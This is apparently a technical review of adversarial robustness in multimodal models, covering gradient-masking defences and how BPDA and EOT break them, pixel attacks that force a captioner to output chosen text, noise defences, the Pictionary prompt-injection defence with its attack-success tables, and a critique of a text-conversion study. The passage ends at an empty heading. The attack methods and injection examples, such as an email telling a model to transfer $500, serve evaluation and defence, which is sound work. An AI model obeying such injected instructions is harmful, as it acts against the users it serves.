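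The attacker compresses the picture, computes the gradient for the compressed version and applies the step to the uncompressed one. This gradient is only approximate, so each step is slightly wrong and the search often needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real transformation. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in the forward pass as well, the attack became many times weaker or failed.

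Random transformations call for expectation over transformation (EOT). A perturbation that works for one random size and position may fail for the next, so the attacker looks for one that works on average:

maximise E_T[ L(T(x + δ)) ] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients. At each step, the attacker therefore draws k random transformations, computes the gradient for each and moves in the direction of

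(1/k) Σᵢ ∇L(Tᵢ(x + δ))

This multiplies the computation per step by k, but k can be small. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws to break a defence that keeps a form of dropout on when the model is in use. If a transformation is both random and impossible to differentiate, the attacker combines EOT with BPDA.

The table shows accuracy under the attacks in the original evaluations and under the new attacks. CIFAR-10 is a set of very small photographs in ten classes.

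| Defence | Dataset | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five transformations, including JPEG | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |

By comparison, adversarial training by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same perturbation limit as the last two rows, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that this method hides gradients, and their attacks didn't push its accuracy below the claimed level.

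Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. A stronger attack later reduced this to 30%, below what adversarial training achieved on its own. The training had used a weak attack on the encoded inputs, so it did not make the model robust to a strong one. Combining adversarial training with a transformation that hides gradients can therefore make the training less effective.

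PixelDefend is the method in the table most similar to diffusion purification. It uses a generative model to find a more probable image close to the input, and its inventors thought an attack through that long computation would be impractical. BPDA avoids backpropagating through the computation by approximating its gradient. Diffusion purification came later and adds randomness, so PixelDefend's 9% doesn't apply to it, but an attacker can still try EOT and BPDA.

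Even a perfect cleaning step might not stop an attack. Athalye and colleagues tested Defense-GAN, which replaces a picture of a handwritten digit with the closest one that a generative model can produce. They found pictures that the generative model could produce but the classifier got wrong. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these unchanged. The real version altered some of them, so the attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

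A reader should suspect hidden gradients if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the picture without limit, if a larger budget makes an attack less successful, or if a white-box attack does worse than perturbations prepared on another model. Thermometer encoding showed the last of these signs. Perturbations prepared on another model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack in the original evaluation had cut it only to 80%.

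### What follows for a captioner

An attacker can't use the identity function to approximate a captioner's gradient, because a caption is text rather than a slightly altered photo. The captioner's choice of words isn't differentiable, so gradients can't pass through it from the final answer back to the pixels. If a test only uses an attack that needs those gradients, the system will look secure for the same reason as the defences above.

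The captioner's internals are differentiable, though, and the attacker can aim at the caption instead of the answer. Suppose the attacker wants the caption c. The search then looks for the δ that minimises

−Σₜ log P( cₜ | earlier tokens of c, x + δ )

Every probability in this sum is a differentiable function of the pixels. Only the final choice of the most probable token is not differentiable, and the attacker doesn't need a gradient for it. If each token of c becomes the most probable one given the tokens before it, the captioner outputs c.

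Converting images to text splits the attack into two easier problems. The attacker first finds a caption that leads the language model to the wrong answer, which takes only some trial and error with text, and then uses PGD to make the captioner write it. The second step works on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 search steps on each of 25 photographs, with three target captions such as "Please Reset Your Password", and the success rate approached 100%.

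Captions that are stable under mild noise can be robust whatever the attacker knows about the model. This is true if no perturbation within the attack budget can make another token more probable than one the captioner chose. To find out whether such a perturbation exists, a developer has to attack the captioner's token probabilities directly. If the captioner samples its words or first resizes the photo at random, the attack also has to average over that randomness.

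### Noise when the model is in use

A recent test of added noise gave much better results than the early defences. Malik and colleagues took LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and added Gaussian or uniform noise to each image just before the model processed it. They also gave the attacker EOT, which averaged the loss over several noisy versions of the image, at noise levels that covered those the defence used. The noise still raised the model's score under their ensemble attack from close to zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and it barely affected performance on clean images.

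Malik and colleagues explain that an attack pushes a picture's features into a region that ordinary pictures don't occupy, where features are unstable. As they increased the noise, the features of attacked pictures moved much further than those of clean pictures. They also moved closer to the features of their clean versions, with cosine similarity rising from 0.53 to 0.71. With their adversarially tuned model, the similarity was already about 0.95 and noise hardly changed it, so noise brought that model only a small further gain.

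Malik and colleagues present the noise as a practical black-box defence and state that it does not protect against fully white-box adaptive attackers. It is unclear where they draw the line, because an attacker who has the weights and averages over the right range of noise already knows nearly everything about this defence. A better-run attack of the same kind might succeed, as one did against random resizing. The inventors of that defence had also tested an attacker who averaged over transformations, and accuracy stayed at 32.8% because the perturbations overfitted to the small, fixed set used. When Athalye and colleagues drew new transformations throughout the search, accuracy fell to zero.

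Unlike JPEG compression, adding noise can be extended into randomized smoothing by taking a vote over the model's outputs on enough noisy copies of the input, but that method's robustness guarantee doesn't extend to LLaVA's single noisy pass.

The small drop in performance on clean images also depends on the amount of noise and on the task, since noise made InternVL2 less helpful and more toxic in the tests with Robust-VLGuard.

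A developer can alter the prompt instead of the picture. Malik and colleagues tested prompts warning that the image might be, or was, adversarially perturbed, and others containing a random string or an unrelated sentence. Other researchers had found that prompt changes help against a weaker attack. Against the ensemble attack, the gains were marginal with ordinary CLIP.

### Pictionary turns text into images

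*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) proposes the reverse of text conversion. Its defence, Pictionary, turns text into an image before the model processes it. Pictionary is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or other document that a model handles for a user, such as a line in an email telling the model to transfer $500.

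The idea rests on models treating instructions in text differently from instructions in images. Zhang and colleagues gave six vision-language models pairs of conflicting instructions, one as text and one as writing in an image. For example, one might ask for a sentence about a cat and the other for one about a dog. The models nearly always followed an instruction given alone, whether it came as text or as an image. When the two conflicted, they followed the text between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as often as the image. This is probably because developers mostly use text to teach models to follow instructions, while models mainly learn to describe images or answer questions about them.

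Pictionary works as follows:

1. The system prompt, the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools stay as text.
2. The software around the model draws every untrusted document and every tool output as black text on a white background. It can't tell which outputs an attacker controls, so it converts them all.
3. The model receives these images in place of the text, with no words removed or rewritten.

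Zhang and colleagues tested ten models with seven fixed attack templates. Their own benchmark, DirectInject, hides the attacker's instruction in a document that the user supplies, while AgentDojo hides it in the output of a tool, such as an email search. They then ran much stronger attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks, combining reinforcement learning, an automated agent that rewrites its attacks after each attempt, and 144 hours of work by seven human experts. They counted a task as successfully attacked if any of the collected attacks worked on it. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the six models in both tests, first with text and then with images.

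| Model | DirectInject, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AgentDojo banking, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 14.3 → 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 97.6 → 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 19.0 → 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 → 0.0 | 29.2 → 7.7 | 83.3 → 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 → 7.1 | 50.8 → 12.3 | 77.8 → 40.0 |
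| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 → 46.4 | 90.0 → 49.2 | 100.0 → 97.8 |

Pictionary never raised the attack success rate, but its benefit varied widely between models. It protected Claude Haiku 4.5 from most of the adaptive attacks but gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite almost no protection against them. If only the fixed attacks had been tested, Pictionary would have appeared to halve Gemini's risk.

The attackers used only the models' responses and had no access to their weights. Hidden gradients therefore can't explain the results, but white-box attacks remain untested. On DirectInject, suffixes that reinforcement learning had optimised as text succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 92.9% of the time as text and 14.3% as images. Optimising new suffixes for images raised the success rate on images to 56.1%. The attackers could choose only the characters, so Pictionary didn't expose the models to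 arbitrary pixel perturbations. If the untrusted input is already an image, Pictionary offers no protection.

Giving a model text as images lowers its performance only slightly when it needs just the meaning of the text. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, three models completed 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks with images. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. Editing code requires exact copying, and one misread character can ruin a correct fix. Long documents also have to be split into pages. On AgentDojo tasks with long tool outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 90% with text, 99% with several pages and only 14% with one tall image, largely because its provider rejects very tall images. Images also cost more to process than the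 same words as text, but the total cost never more than doubled.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect by turning the text into speech. The success rate of the fixed attacks on DirectInject fell from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

### What this implies for converting images into text

Text conversion, by contrast, moves instructions from images into text, where models are more likely to obey them. A vision-language model that directly processes the photographed insurance form receives "approve this claim" as part of an image, but a converter would copy those words into a text prompt. The conversion may then make the attack more effective, even if it removes every adversarial pixel.

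This is consistent with the results of Gou and colleagues, whose models refused harmful requests more often without the image. Refusing a harmful request and ignoring a stranger's instruction are separate behaviours, and Zhang and colleagues argue that models both refuse and obey less readily when the content comes as an image. Text conversion therefore suits a system whose main risk is a user who asks for something harmful, but it could be a poor choice if the user is honest and the danger comes from someone else's documents.

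The second half of this argument is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues compared identical words as text and as images but didn't test captions. A caption such as "a form with a handwritten note that asks for approval" describes the instruction instead of giving it, which could make a model less likely to obey it. Extracting the writing word for word, as DefenSee does, offers less of this protection. The best test would compare how often a model obeys the same instructions when they are presented as photos, captions of those photos and exact transcripts.

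The difference between text and images also depends on training. In Qwen3.5-9B, instruction tuning raised the success rate of injected text from 2.4% to 69.0%, but that of injected images only from 0% to 4.8%. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three other models on harmless instructions written in images, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Models that learn to operate computers from screenshots may also become more vulnerable to these attacks. Pictionary would then protect them less, and converting their images to text would add less risk.

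## What did the direct comparison find?

In August 2024, Tsai and colleagues tested noise training, dropout and PGD training against text conversion on three datasets. Text conversion scored best in almost every test. The version they published in April 2025 at AAAI, an AI conference, has the same results tables and conclusion. However, the systems differed in much more than the defence, so the results don't show that text conversion alone caused the better scores.

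### Eight systems and three tests

The datasets are again PetFinder, Airbnb and Avito, and every example combines a photo, text and a table of facts. All three are fairly small. Tsai's dissertation lists 13,453 examples for PetFinder, 12,184 for Airbnb and 7,000 for Avito in the TAMML experiments.

The comparison covers eight systems:

- Kosmos-2 and Flamingo, two vision-language models with no robustness training.
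- Three predictors that work on embeddings. One learns with Gaussian noise, one with dropout and one with PGD.
- Three text-conversion systems. The "naive" one learns from the converted text as it is, the "random" one also learns from paraphrases, and the "adversarial" one also learns from misleading variants.

The text-conversion systems share most of their parts with TAMML, including GPT-4-Vision's captions. Mixtral 8x7B does the summarising and reasoning.

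The noise test damages photos, texts and tables at five levels of severity. The reordering test averages scores over all orders of the three modalities, and the missing-modality test averages them over different combinations of missing inputs. Every score is an average of three runs.

### Adversarial prompting

Text consists of discrete tokens, so PGD can't alter a description in tiny steps. Tsai and colleagues instead ask a language model to write harmful training examples. They were concerned that captioning models give similar captions to different photos, which leaves the predictor with too little variety to learn from. The method has three steps:

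1. A language model paraphrases the text x, or the program adds tokens that carry almost no meaning, such as line breaks or extra question marks. The result is x′.
2. The program picks an instruction from a prepared set. It may tell the language model to add noise, leave out important information or change the order.
3. The language model follows the instruction in the way that pushes the meaning furthest towards the opposite label.

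They write the procedure as

x_adv = LLM(x′, inst, label, T)

where inst is the instruction, label is the correct answer and T is the temperature, which controls how varied the language model's wording is. The "random" system uses only step 1.

For example, a listing might describe an old dog with a skin condition that waited months for a home. A misleading variant might leave out the skin condition and emphasize the dog's gentle nature. The predictor is still trained to predict a slow adoption, so it has to use the remaining clues, such as age.

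The method resembles adversarial training but doesn't search for the worst case. PGD searches for it by following the gradient of the attacked model's loss. The formula above contains neither the predictor's loss nor its weights, so the language model has no direct information about what will mislead the predictor.

The text changes have no perturbation budget either. A photo of an old dog still shows an old dog after a change of 4/255 per colour value, but a language model can turn the dog into a puppy, which may make the original label wrong for the new text. Tsai and colleagues also don't define "opposite label", which is unclear when the label is a price.

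The adversarial perturbations seem fairly mild. In Tsai's dissertation, a predictor trained without perturbed text scored 0.383 on PetFinder when the test text contained both random and adversarial perturbations. A predictor trained on both kinds scored 0.397, only 1.4 points more. A predictor trained only on adversarial perturbations scored 0.391 on random ones, while one trained only on random perturbations scored 0.384 on adversarial ones. Tsai takes this as a sign that adversarial prompting is the more demanding form of training, but the difference is only 0.7 points.

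### Results with reordered inputs

The tables show accuracy for PetFinder (higher is better) and prediction error for Airbnb and Avito (lower is better). The numbers in brackets are the retained performance from the "Drop" column.

| System, reordered inputs | PetFinder | Airbnb | Avito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 0.371 (0.883) | 0.285 (0.954) | 0.043 (0.953) |
| Flamingo | 0.374 (0.890) | 0.283 (0.961) | 0.044 (0.931) |
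| Gaussian noise | 0.296 (0.704) | 0.478 (0.569) | 0.080 (0.512) |
| Dropout | 0.313 (0.745) | 0.430 (0.632) | 0.067 (0.611) |
| PGD training | 0.302 (0.719) | 0.470 (0.578) | 0.069 (0.594) |
| Conversion, naive | 0.386 (0.919) | 0.277 (0.981) | 0.042 (0.976) |
| Conversion, random | 0.390 (0.928) | 0.280 (0.871) | 0.043 (0.953) |
| Conversion, adversarial | 0.397 (0.945) | 0.274 (0.992) | 0.042 (0.977) |

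The three embedding predictors did very badly, as Tsai and colleagues expected, because training with noise, dropout or PGD does not prepare a fusion predictor for features in unfamiliar positions. Three modalities have six possible orders, and the PGD-trained predictor averages 0.302 across them. If it scores 0.42 in the order it learned, it averages about 0.28 in the other five.

This failure would be easy to prevent in practice. The system must already identify which input is the photo to send it to the image encoder, so it can also put the resulting embedding in the right place. The reordering test shows one way text is more convenient, but it isn't evidence against the training methods.

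### Results with missing inputs

| System, missing inputs | PetFinder | Airbnb | Avito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 0.302 (0.719) | 0.320 (0.851) | 0.050 (0.824) |
| Flamingo | 0.310 (0.738) | 0.318 (0.855) | 0.051 (0.803) |
| Gaussian noise | 0.323 (0.769) | 0.319 (0.852) | 0.049 (0.836) |
| Dropout | 0.310 (0.738) | 0.320 (0.850) | 0.050 (0.824) |
| PGD training | 0.330 (0.785) | 0.308 (0.883) | 0.048 (0.854) |
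| Conversion, naive | 0.362 (0.861) | 0.309 (0.880) | 0.047 (0.872) |
| Conversion, random | 0.370 (0.881) | 0.310 (0.877) | 0.047 (0.871) |
| Conversion, adversarial | 0.378 (0.900) | 0.302 (0.899) | 0.046 (0.891) |

On PetFinder, naive conversion beat PGD training by 3.2 points, and conversion with adversarial prompting beat it by 4.8. Conversion's advantage was much smaller on the other two datasets. On Airbnb, PGD training had a slightly lower error than naive conversion, and adversarial prompting's error was only 2% lower than PGD training's. On Avito, naive conversion's error was about 2% lower than PGD training's.

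Tsai and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between runs. If they tested on a fifth of the PetFinder listings, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points. They presumably tested all systems on the same listings, which makes comparisons between them more precise, so a lead of 3.2 points is probably real. The 0.8-point difference between adversarial and random perturbation could easily be due to chance.

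Longer training may also explain part of the gain from adversarial prompting. Tsai and colleagues state that adversarial training ran for up to ten times as many iterations as regular training, but they don't say whether this applied to PGD, adversarial prompting or both.

More importantly, the training methods in this comparison weren't designed for missing inputs. Ordinary dropout almost never removes a whole photo, and it had the lowest PetFinder score of the three. Tsai and colleagues didn't include modality dropout or the joint training that Sui and colleagues tested, either of which would have been a natural comparison.

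### The noise test and the ablation

Tsai and colleagues present the noise results mainly as curves, but they give a few numbers for PetFinder in the text. Accuracy dropped by 11.3% for conversion with adversarial prompting, 15.2% for "the robust training method" and 28.5% for the vision-language models. These drops correspond to accuracies of about 0.373, 0.356 and 0.300, relative to a clean accuracy of 0.42. They don't specify in the text which of the three training methods lost 15.2%, and they give no number there for naive conversion.

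That number appears in their ablation, which removes parts of the system one at a time:

| System on PetFinder | Noisy | Reordered | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with Mixtral 8x7B | 0.403 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Without adversarial prompting | 0.366 | 0.386 | 0.362 |
| Without summarising and reasoning | 0.373 | 0.383 | 0.363 |
| Without either | 0.334 | 0.373 | 0.302 |

The scores without adversarial prompting match those of naive conversion in the main tables, so naive conversion still includes Mixtral's summary and reasoning. The last row shows conversion using only captions and template sentences. With missing inputs, it scored 0.302, below all three training methods.

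This may explain why Tsai and colleagues conclude that text-centric alignment is "less robust compared to other robust training techniques". Their tables show the opposite for naive conversion on PetFinder, with both reordered and missing inputs. The conclusion does fit bare conversion when inputs are missing.

It might also fit naive conversion under noise. The full system scores 0.403 under noise in the ablation but about 0.373 according to the text, so the two numbers probably refer to different noise levels. If the ablation averages over all levels and the text reports only the highest, then 0.366 is naive conversion's average and 0.356 is the training method's worst score. The training method's average could easily be higher than naive conversion's, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

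In the ablation, the benefits of the two added parts overlap when inputs are missing. Either part alone raises accuracy from 0.302 to about 0.362, and both together raise it only to 0.378. Under noise, the benefits are nearly additive, with gains of 3.2 and 3.9 points separately and 6.9 together. The choice of language model hardly matters, as GPT-4o improved on Mixtral by at most 0.5 points in any of the three tests.

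Tsai's dissertation also tests the full system under harsher noise. Before conversion, it adds heavy Gaussian noise to the photos, drops columns from the tables and inserts random tokens into the texts. Damaging one modality while leaving the others intact lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.2 points, but damaging all three lowered it from 0.397 to 0.327, or to 0.293 without adversarial prompting. The test did not include any of the noise-trained, dropout-trained or PGD-trained predictors.

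### Each method's own clean score

The bracketed numbers for PetFinder are all calculated from the same clean accuracy of about 0.42, so they don't show how far each system fell from its own clean score. The numbers for Airbnb and Avito have the same problem, with shared clean errors of about 0.272 and 0.041 respectively.

The entry of 0.871 for random perturbation with reordered Airbnb inputs doesn't fit and is almost certainly a misprint for 0.971. Multiplying 0.280 by 0.871 gives a clean error of 0.244, while multiplying it by 0.971 gives 0.272. Taken at face value, 0.871 would mean that reordering reduced this system's performance by 13% rather than about 3%. The misprint appears in the preprint, the published version by Tsai and colleagues, and the dissertation.

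Tsai's dissertation lets us estimate the missing clean scores. With Mixtral and all three modalities, TAMML scored 0.395 on PetFinder. With one or two of its training modalities missing, it averaged 0.363 over the six possible combinations. Naive conversion scored almost the same, 0.362, so the two systems are probably very similar. Relative to 0.395, naive conversion retained 92% of its performance, not 86%. The dissertation reports a clean accuracy of 0.397 for the adversarially prompted system, which raises its retained performance from 90% to 95%.

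These corrections favour conversion, but they also show a system scoring higher under noise (0.403) than on clean inputs (0.397), which shouldn't happen. Either the two numbers come from different set-ups, or the results vary by more than half a percentage point for reasons unrelated to the noise.

The embedding predictors need the same correction, but the dissertation doesn't give their clean scores. It does compare ordinary embedding predictors with TAMML when both train and test on the same incomplete set of inputs, so no input is unexpectedly missing. The last row is the average of the six above it.

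| Inputs in training and in use (PetFinder) | Embeddings | Text conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.352 | 0.382 |
| Photo | 0.273 | 0.369 |
| Table | 0.429 | 0.394 |
| Text and photo | 0.286 | 0.400 |
| Text and table | 0.411 | 0.404 |
| Photo and table | 0.403 | 0.408 |
| Average | 0.359 | 0.393 |

On PetFinder, naive text conversion scored an average of 3.4 points higher than PGD training when inputs were intact (0.393 versus 0.359) and 3.2 points higher in the missing-modality test (0.362 versus 0.330). The unexpected loss of inputs lowered the score by about 3.1 points for conversion and 2.9 points for PGD training. On this estimate, naive conversion was more accurate than PGD training but not more robust.

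The estimate is rough because it assumes that both sets of experiments used the same encoders and that the missing-modality test weighted the six combinations equally. It also takes the embedding scores from ordinary training. PGD training may have started from a lower score, in which case it would have lost even less.

### Unequal models

Most of text conversion's lead in the last table comes from the photos. With the photo alone, conversion scored 0.369 and the embedding predictor 0.273. With tabular data alone, the embedding predictor was ahead by 3.5 points. Adding photos to text lowered the embedding predictor's score from 0.352 to 0.286.

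A likely reason is the difference between the image models. GPT-4-Vision is a large commercial model that can name a breed or notice a wound. According to Tsai, the embedding predictors in the TAMML experiments used the embedding layer of a Vision Transformer, which cuts a photo into patches and turns each into a vector. They would have to learn to recognise dogs from these vectors, using at most 13,453 listings.

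As in the TAMML experiments, the embedding predictors lack the language model's general knowledge, such as which pets people want. This knowledge can make up for noise or missing inputs, though it isn't specifically a defence against either.

When discussing modality mismatch in the dissertation, Tsai acknowledges that text and embeddings cannot be compared directly because they come from different foundation models. The test with captions and embeddings from the same model avoids this problem, but it did not include noise or any of the training defences. The comparison with PGD training does not control for the difference in foundation models.

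It is also hard to know how well the competing defences were set up, because Tsai and colleagues don't report the strength of the training noise, the dropout rate, or the budget and number of steps for PGD. They don't say whether PGD altered the pixels or the embeddings either.

### No attack on the images

None of the three tests includes an attacker, so they don't measure the protection against attacks that PGD training is meant to provide. PGD training still had the best PetFinder score of the three training methods when inputs were missing, but this is a side effect of training against attacks.

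The comparison also didn't test text conversion against someone deliberately perturbing a photo to change GPT-4-Vision's caption. A developer who used these tables to choose conversion over PGD training as a defense against attacks would be relying on tests of accidental corruption.

### Newer competitors

More recent training methods would be stronger baselines. In *Wasserstein Modality Alignment Makes Your Multimodal Transformer More Robust*, Zhi and colleagues train a transformer to bring the tokens of different modalities closer together, measuring the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. The method adds no trainable parameters and keeps the inputs as embeddings. On four datasets with two or three modalities, they report better accuracy and better robustness to noise and missing inputs than all the methods they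 compared it with.

*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* introduces VARMAT, an improved form of adversarial training that estimates each modality's vulnerability during training and takes it into account. Its premise is that modalities contribute differently to a model's robustness, so training against an attack that treats them all alike works poorly. Distinguishing between modalities could make a large difference on PetFinder, where the table seems to matter much more to the embedding predictors than the photo does.

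Tsai, Yen and colleagues have also published the final version of TAMML, titled *Text-centric Alignment for Bridging Test-time Unseen Modality*, but it is still about unfamiliar combinations of modalities.

### A fairer experiment

A fair test would use one open vision-language model, such as Kosmos-2, to produce both the image embeddings and the captions. GPT-4-Vision is unsuitable because a white-box attack needs the captioner's weights. Every predictor should have the same size, the same number of training steps and the same number of attempts at tuning. The following systems would separate the effects that the original comparison mixes together:

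| Input to the predictor | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Clean, Gaussian noise, modality dropout or PGD | Compares the training methods |
| Captions and template sentences | Clean | Measures the text format by itself |
| Captions and template sentences | Whole inputs removed at random | Gives text the same preparation as modality dropout |
| The same text with a language model's summary and reasoning | Clean | Measures what the language model adds |
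| Embeddings with the language model's reasoning as extra text | Clean | Tests whether embeddings benefit as much from that knowledge |
| Captions and template sentences | Random paraphrases or adversarial prompting | Tests whether misleading content helps more than variety |

The researchers would first measure every system on clean inputs, then under noise and with missing inputs. They would have to add noise to the original photo, before the captioner processes it, and should include some noise levels outside the training range. They could keep the reordering test if each embedding carries a label for its modality.

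Every system would face a PGD attack on the pixels, with the same perturbation budget and number of steps. The attack would maximise the prediction loss of the embedding predictors. For text conversion, it would target the captioner's token probabilities, because an attack that needs gradients through the finished caption would make conversion look safer than it is.

PetFinder is a poor dataset for testing attacks on photos. Heavy noise on the photos lowered the full text-conversion system's score by only 1.2 points, so even a perfect attack on the photo might change few predictions, and every defence would look strong. Testing the attack requires a task that people can't solve without the image, such as answering questions about details in a photo.

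PetFinder is large enough for testing noise and missing inputs if the researchers use cross-validation, so that every listing is tested once. If exactly one of two systems is right on 30% of the listings, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.30 / 13,453), or about 0.5 points. That is precise enough to confirm a lead of 3 points, but not one of 0.8.

Each result should include the system's clean score, its score under disturbance, and the share of its clean score that it retains. If captions and template sentences alone beat embeddings on both of the last two measures, the advantage comes from the text format. If conversion does better only with the language model's reasoning, and adding the same reasoning to embeddings improves them just as much, a developer could keep the embeddings and add the language model.

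## Where do the training methods fail under distribution shift?

Training with noise, dropout or PGD prepares a model for disturbances the developer chose in advance. It sometimes helps with other disturbances too, but it can also make a model perform worse than one with no defence. The best-studied case of this harm involves fog.

### Noise training and fog

In 2019, Ford and colleagues found that both Gaussian noise augmentation and adversarial training made image classifiers better at handling noise and many kinds of blur, but worse at handling fog and low contrast. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this using the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves make up edges and texture. Most of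 the energy in a photograph is at low frequencies.

A corruption C turns a picture X into C(X), and the change C(X) − X has frequencies of its own. Gaussian noise has equal energy at every frequency, so it drowns the weak fine detail of a photograph long before the broad shapes. Low contrast works differently. If it moves every pixel towards the average grey m, so that C(X) = m + c(X − m) with c below 1, then

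C(X) − X = −(1 − c)(X − m)

This change has the same mix of frequencies as the picture, mostly low ones. Fog also acts mainly on low frequencies. On this account, noise training makes a model rely less on fine detail and more on broad shapes, which helps when a corruption damages detail but hurts when it alters broad areas.

To test the idea, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, all at the same total strength, and recorded the error rate. The ordinary classifier failed at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. The next table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severity levels for each corruption. AutoAugment is a varied mix of image changes that its developers had tuned for accuracy on clean images.

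| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

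Noise training raised accuracy under shot noise by almost 25 points and lowered it under low contrast by about as much. It produced a large gain for glass blur and a small loss for motion blur. On ImageNet, noise training also raised accuracy under Gaussian noise, from 44.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it in fog, from 57.2% to 47.4%.

Both methods raised average accuracy, but noise training improved the mean corruption error by only 2%, and adversarial training made it 8% worse than with no defence. This common alternative measure divides the model's error on each corruption by an ordinary model's error and then averages the ratios, so it gives a lot of weight to corruptions on which an ordinary model makes few errors. For example, adversarial training raised the error on brightened pictures from 5% to 13%, a ratio of about 2.6.

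Removing fine detail without any noise training tests the frequency account more directly. When Yin and colleagues filtered out high frequencies before classification, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% under Gaussian blur and fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog. Noise training may also fail at low contrast for a simpler reason. It teaches a model to ignore small differences between pixels, and low contrast makes all the differences small.

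But this account doesn't show how to fix the problem. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise that matched fog's strength at every frequency, and its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much, but can't ignore low ones because they contain most of the picture. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to the noise, which destroys the normal statistics of a photograph.

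More varied training works better. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. They also trained classifiers on all the available corruptions except the one being tested. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy under low contrast from 82.3% to 90.2%, but in fog only from 90.0% to 90.6%. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) adds wave patterns of many frequencies to a varied mixture of this kind and reports a large drop in errors across the whole range.

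Yin and colleagues tested only convolutional classifiers, which process an image through small sliding filters. CLIP's usual image encoder is a transformer that divides the image into patches, so it may have different weaknesses.

### Everyday damage in current vision-language models

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families for those weak points. They used 42 kinds of damage, each at three levels of severity, and seven changes that have no severity levels, such as flipping the picture, for 133 settings in total. Their main averages cover nine models that answered without a separate reasoning step.

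How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the models lost. On MMBench, severe darkening lowered average accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur, which jumbles neighbouring pixels, lowered it by 8.1. The three Qwen models lost an average of 4.0 points under severe darkening, and the other models lost about 0.4. Glass blur lowered the InternVL models' accuracy more when it was mild (9.8 points) than when it was severe (7.1).

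The most severe upsampling, which fills in new pixels by interpolation, was the worst setting on MMBench for every model, lowering scores by 26.3 to 33.9 points. Molmo2-8B fell from 88.4% to 54.5%. It scores 40.0% without the picture, so upsampling removed about 70% of the benefit of having one. Severe elastic distortion, which bends the picture locally, lowered scores by 23 to 26 points across the four families. Severe JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 0.3 points. Neither fog nor low contrast was among the five most harmful corruptions for any of the nine models at any severity.

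Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the patches. Darkening and compression leave each patch's content in place, but glass blur and resampling disturb the local structure that the encoder learned to recognise. They recommend adding resampling, bending, blur and flips to training instead of relying on generic noise, but they didn't train a model this way. Flipping a picture can also change the right answer to a question about left and right, so flips need care. Such questions may account for part of the 6.9 points that models lost on mirrored pictures.

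The study tests models as their developers released them and doesn't compare versions with and without noise training, so any lesson about noise training is an inference. The evidence from older classifiers is mixed. Noise training could help with glass blur, since it raised accuracy under that blur by about 24 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. It could also help with severe shot noise, which lowered the InternVL and Gemma models' scores by over 12 points. For elastic distortion, noise training lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 3.6 on ImageNet. Yin and colleagues didn't test upsampling. Noise lowers a Qwen model's score by about 5 points at worst, and there is no evidence that training on noise alone would protect the model against damage that lowers its score by 29 points.

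### Attacks on shifted pictures

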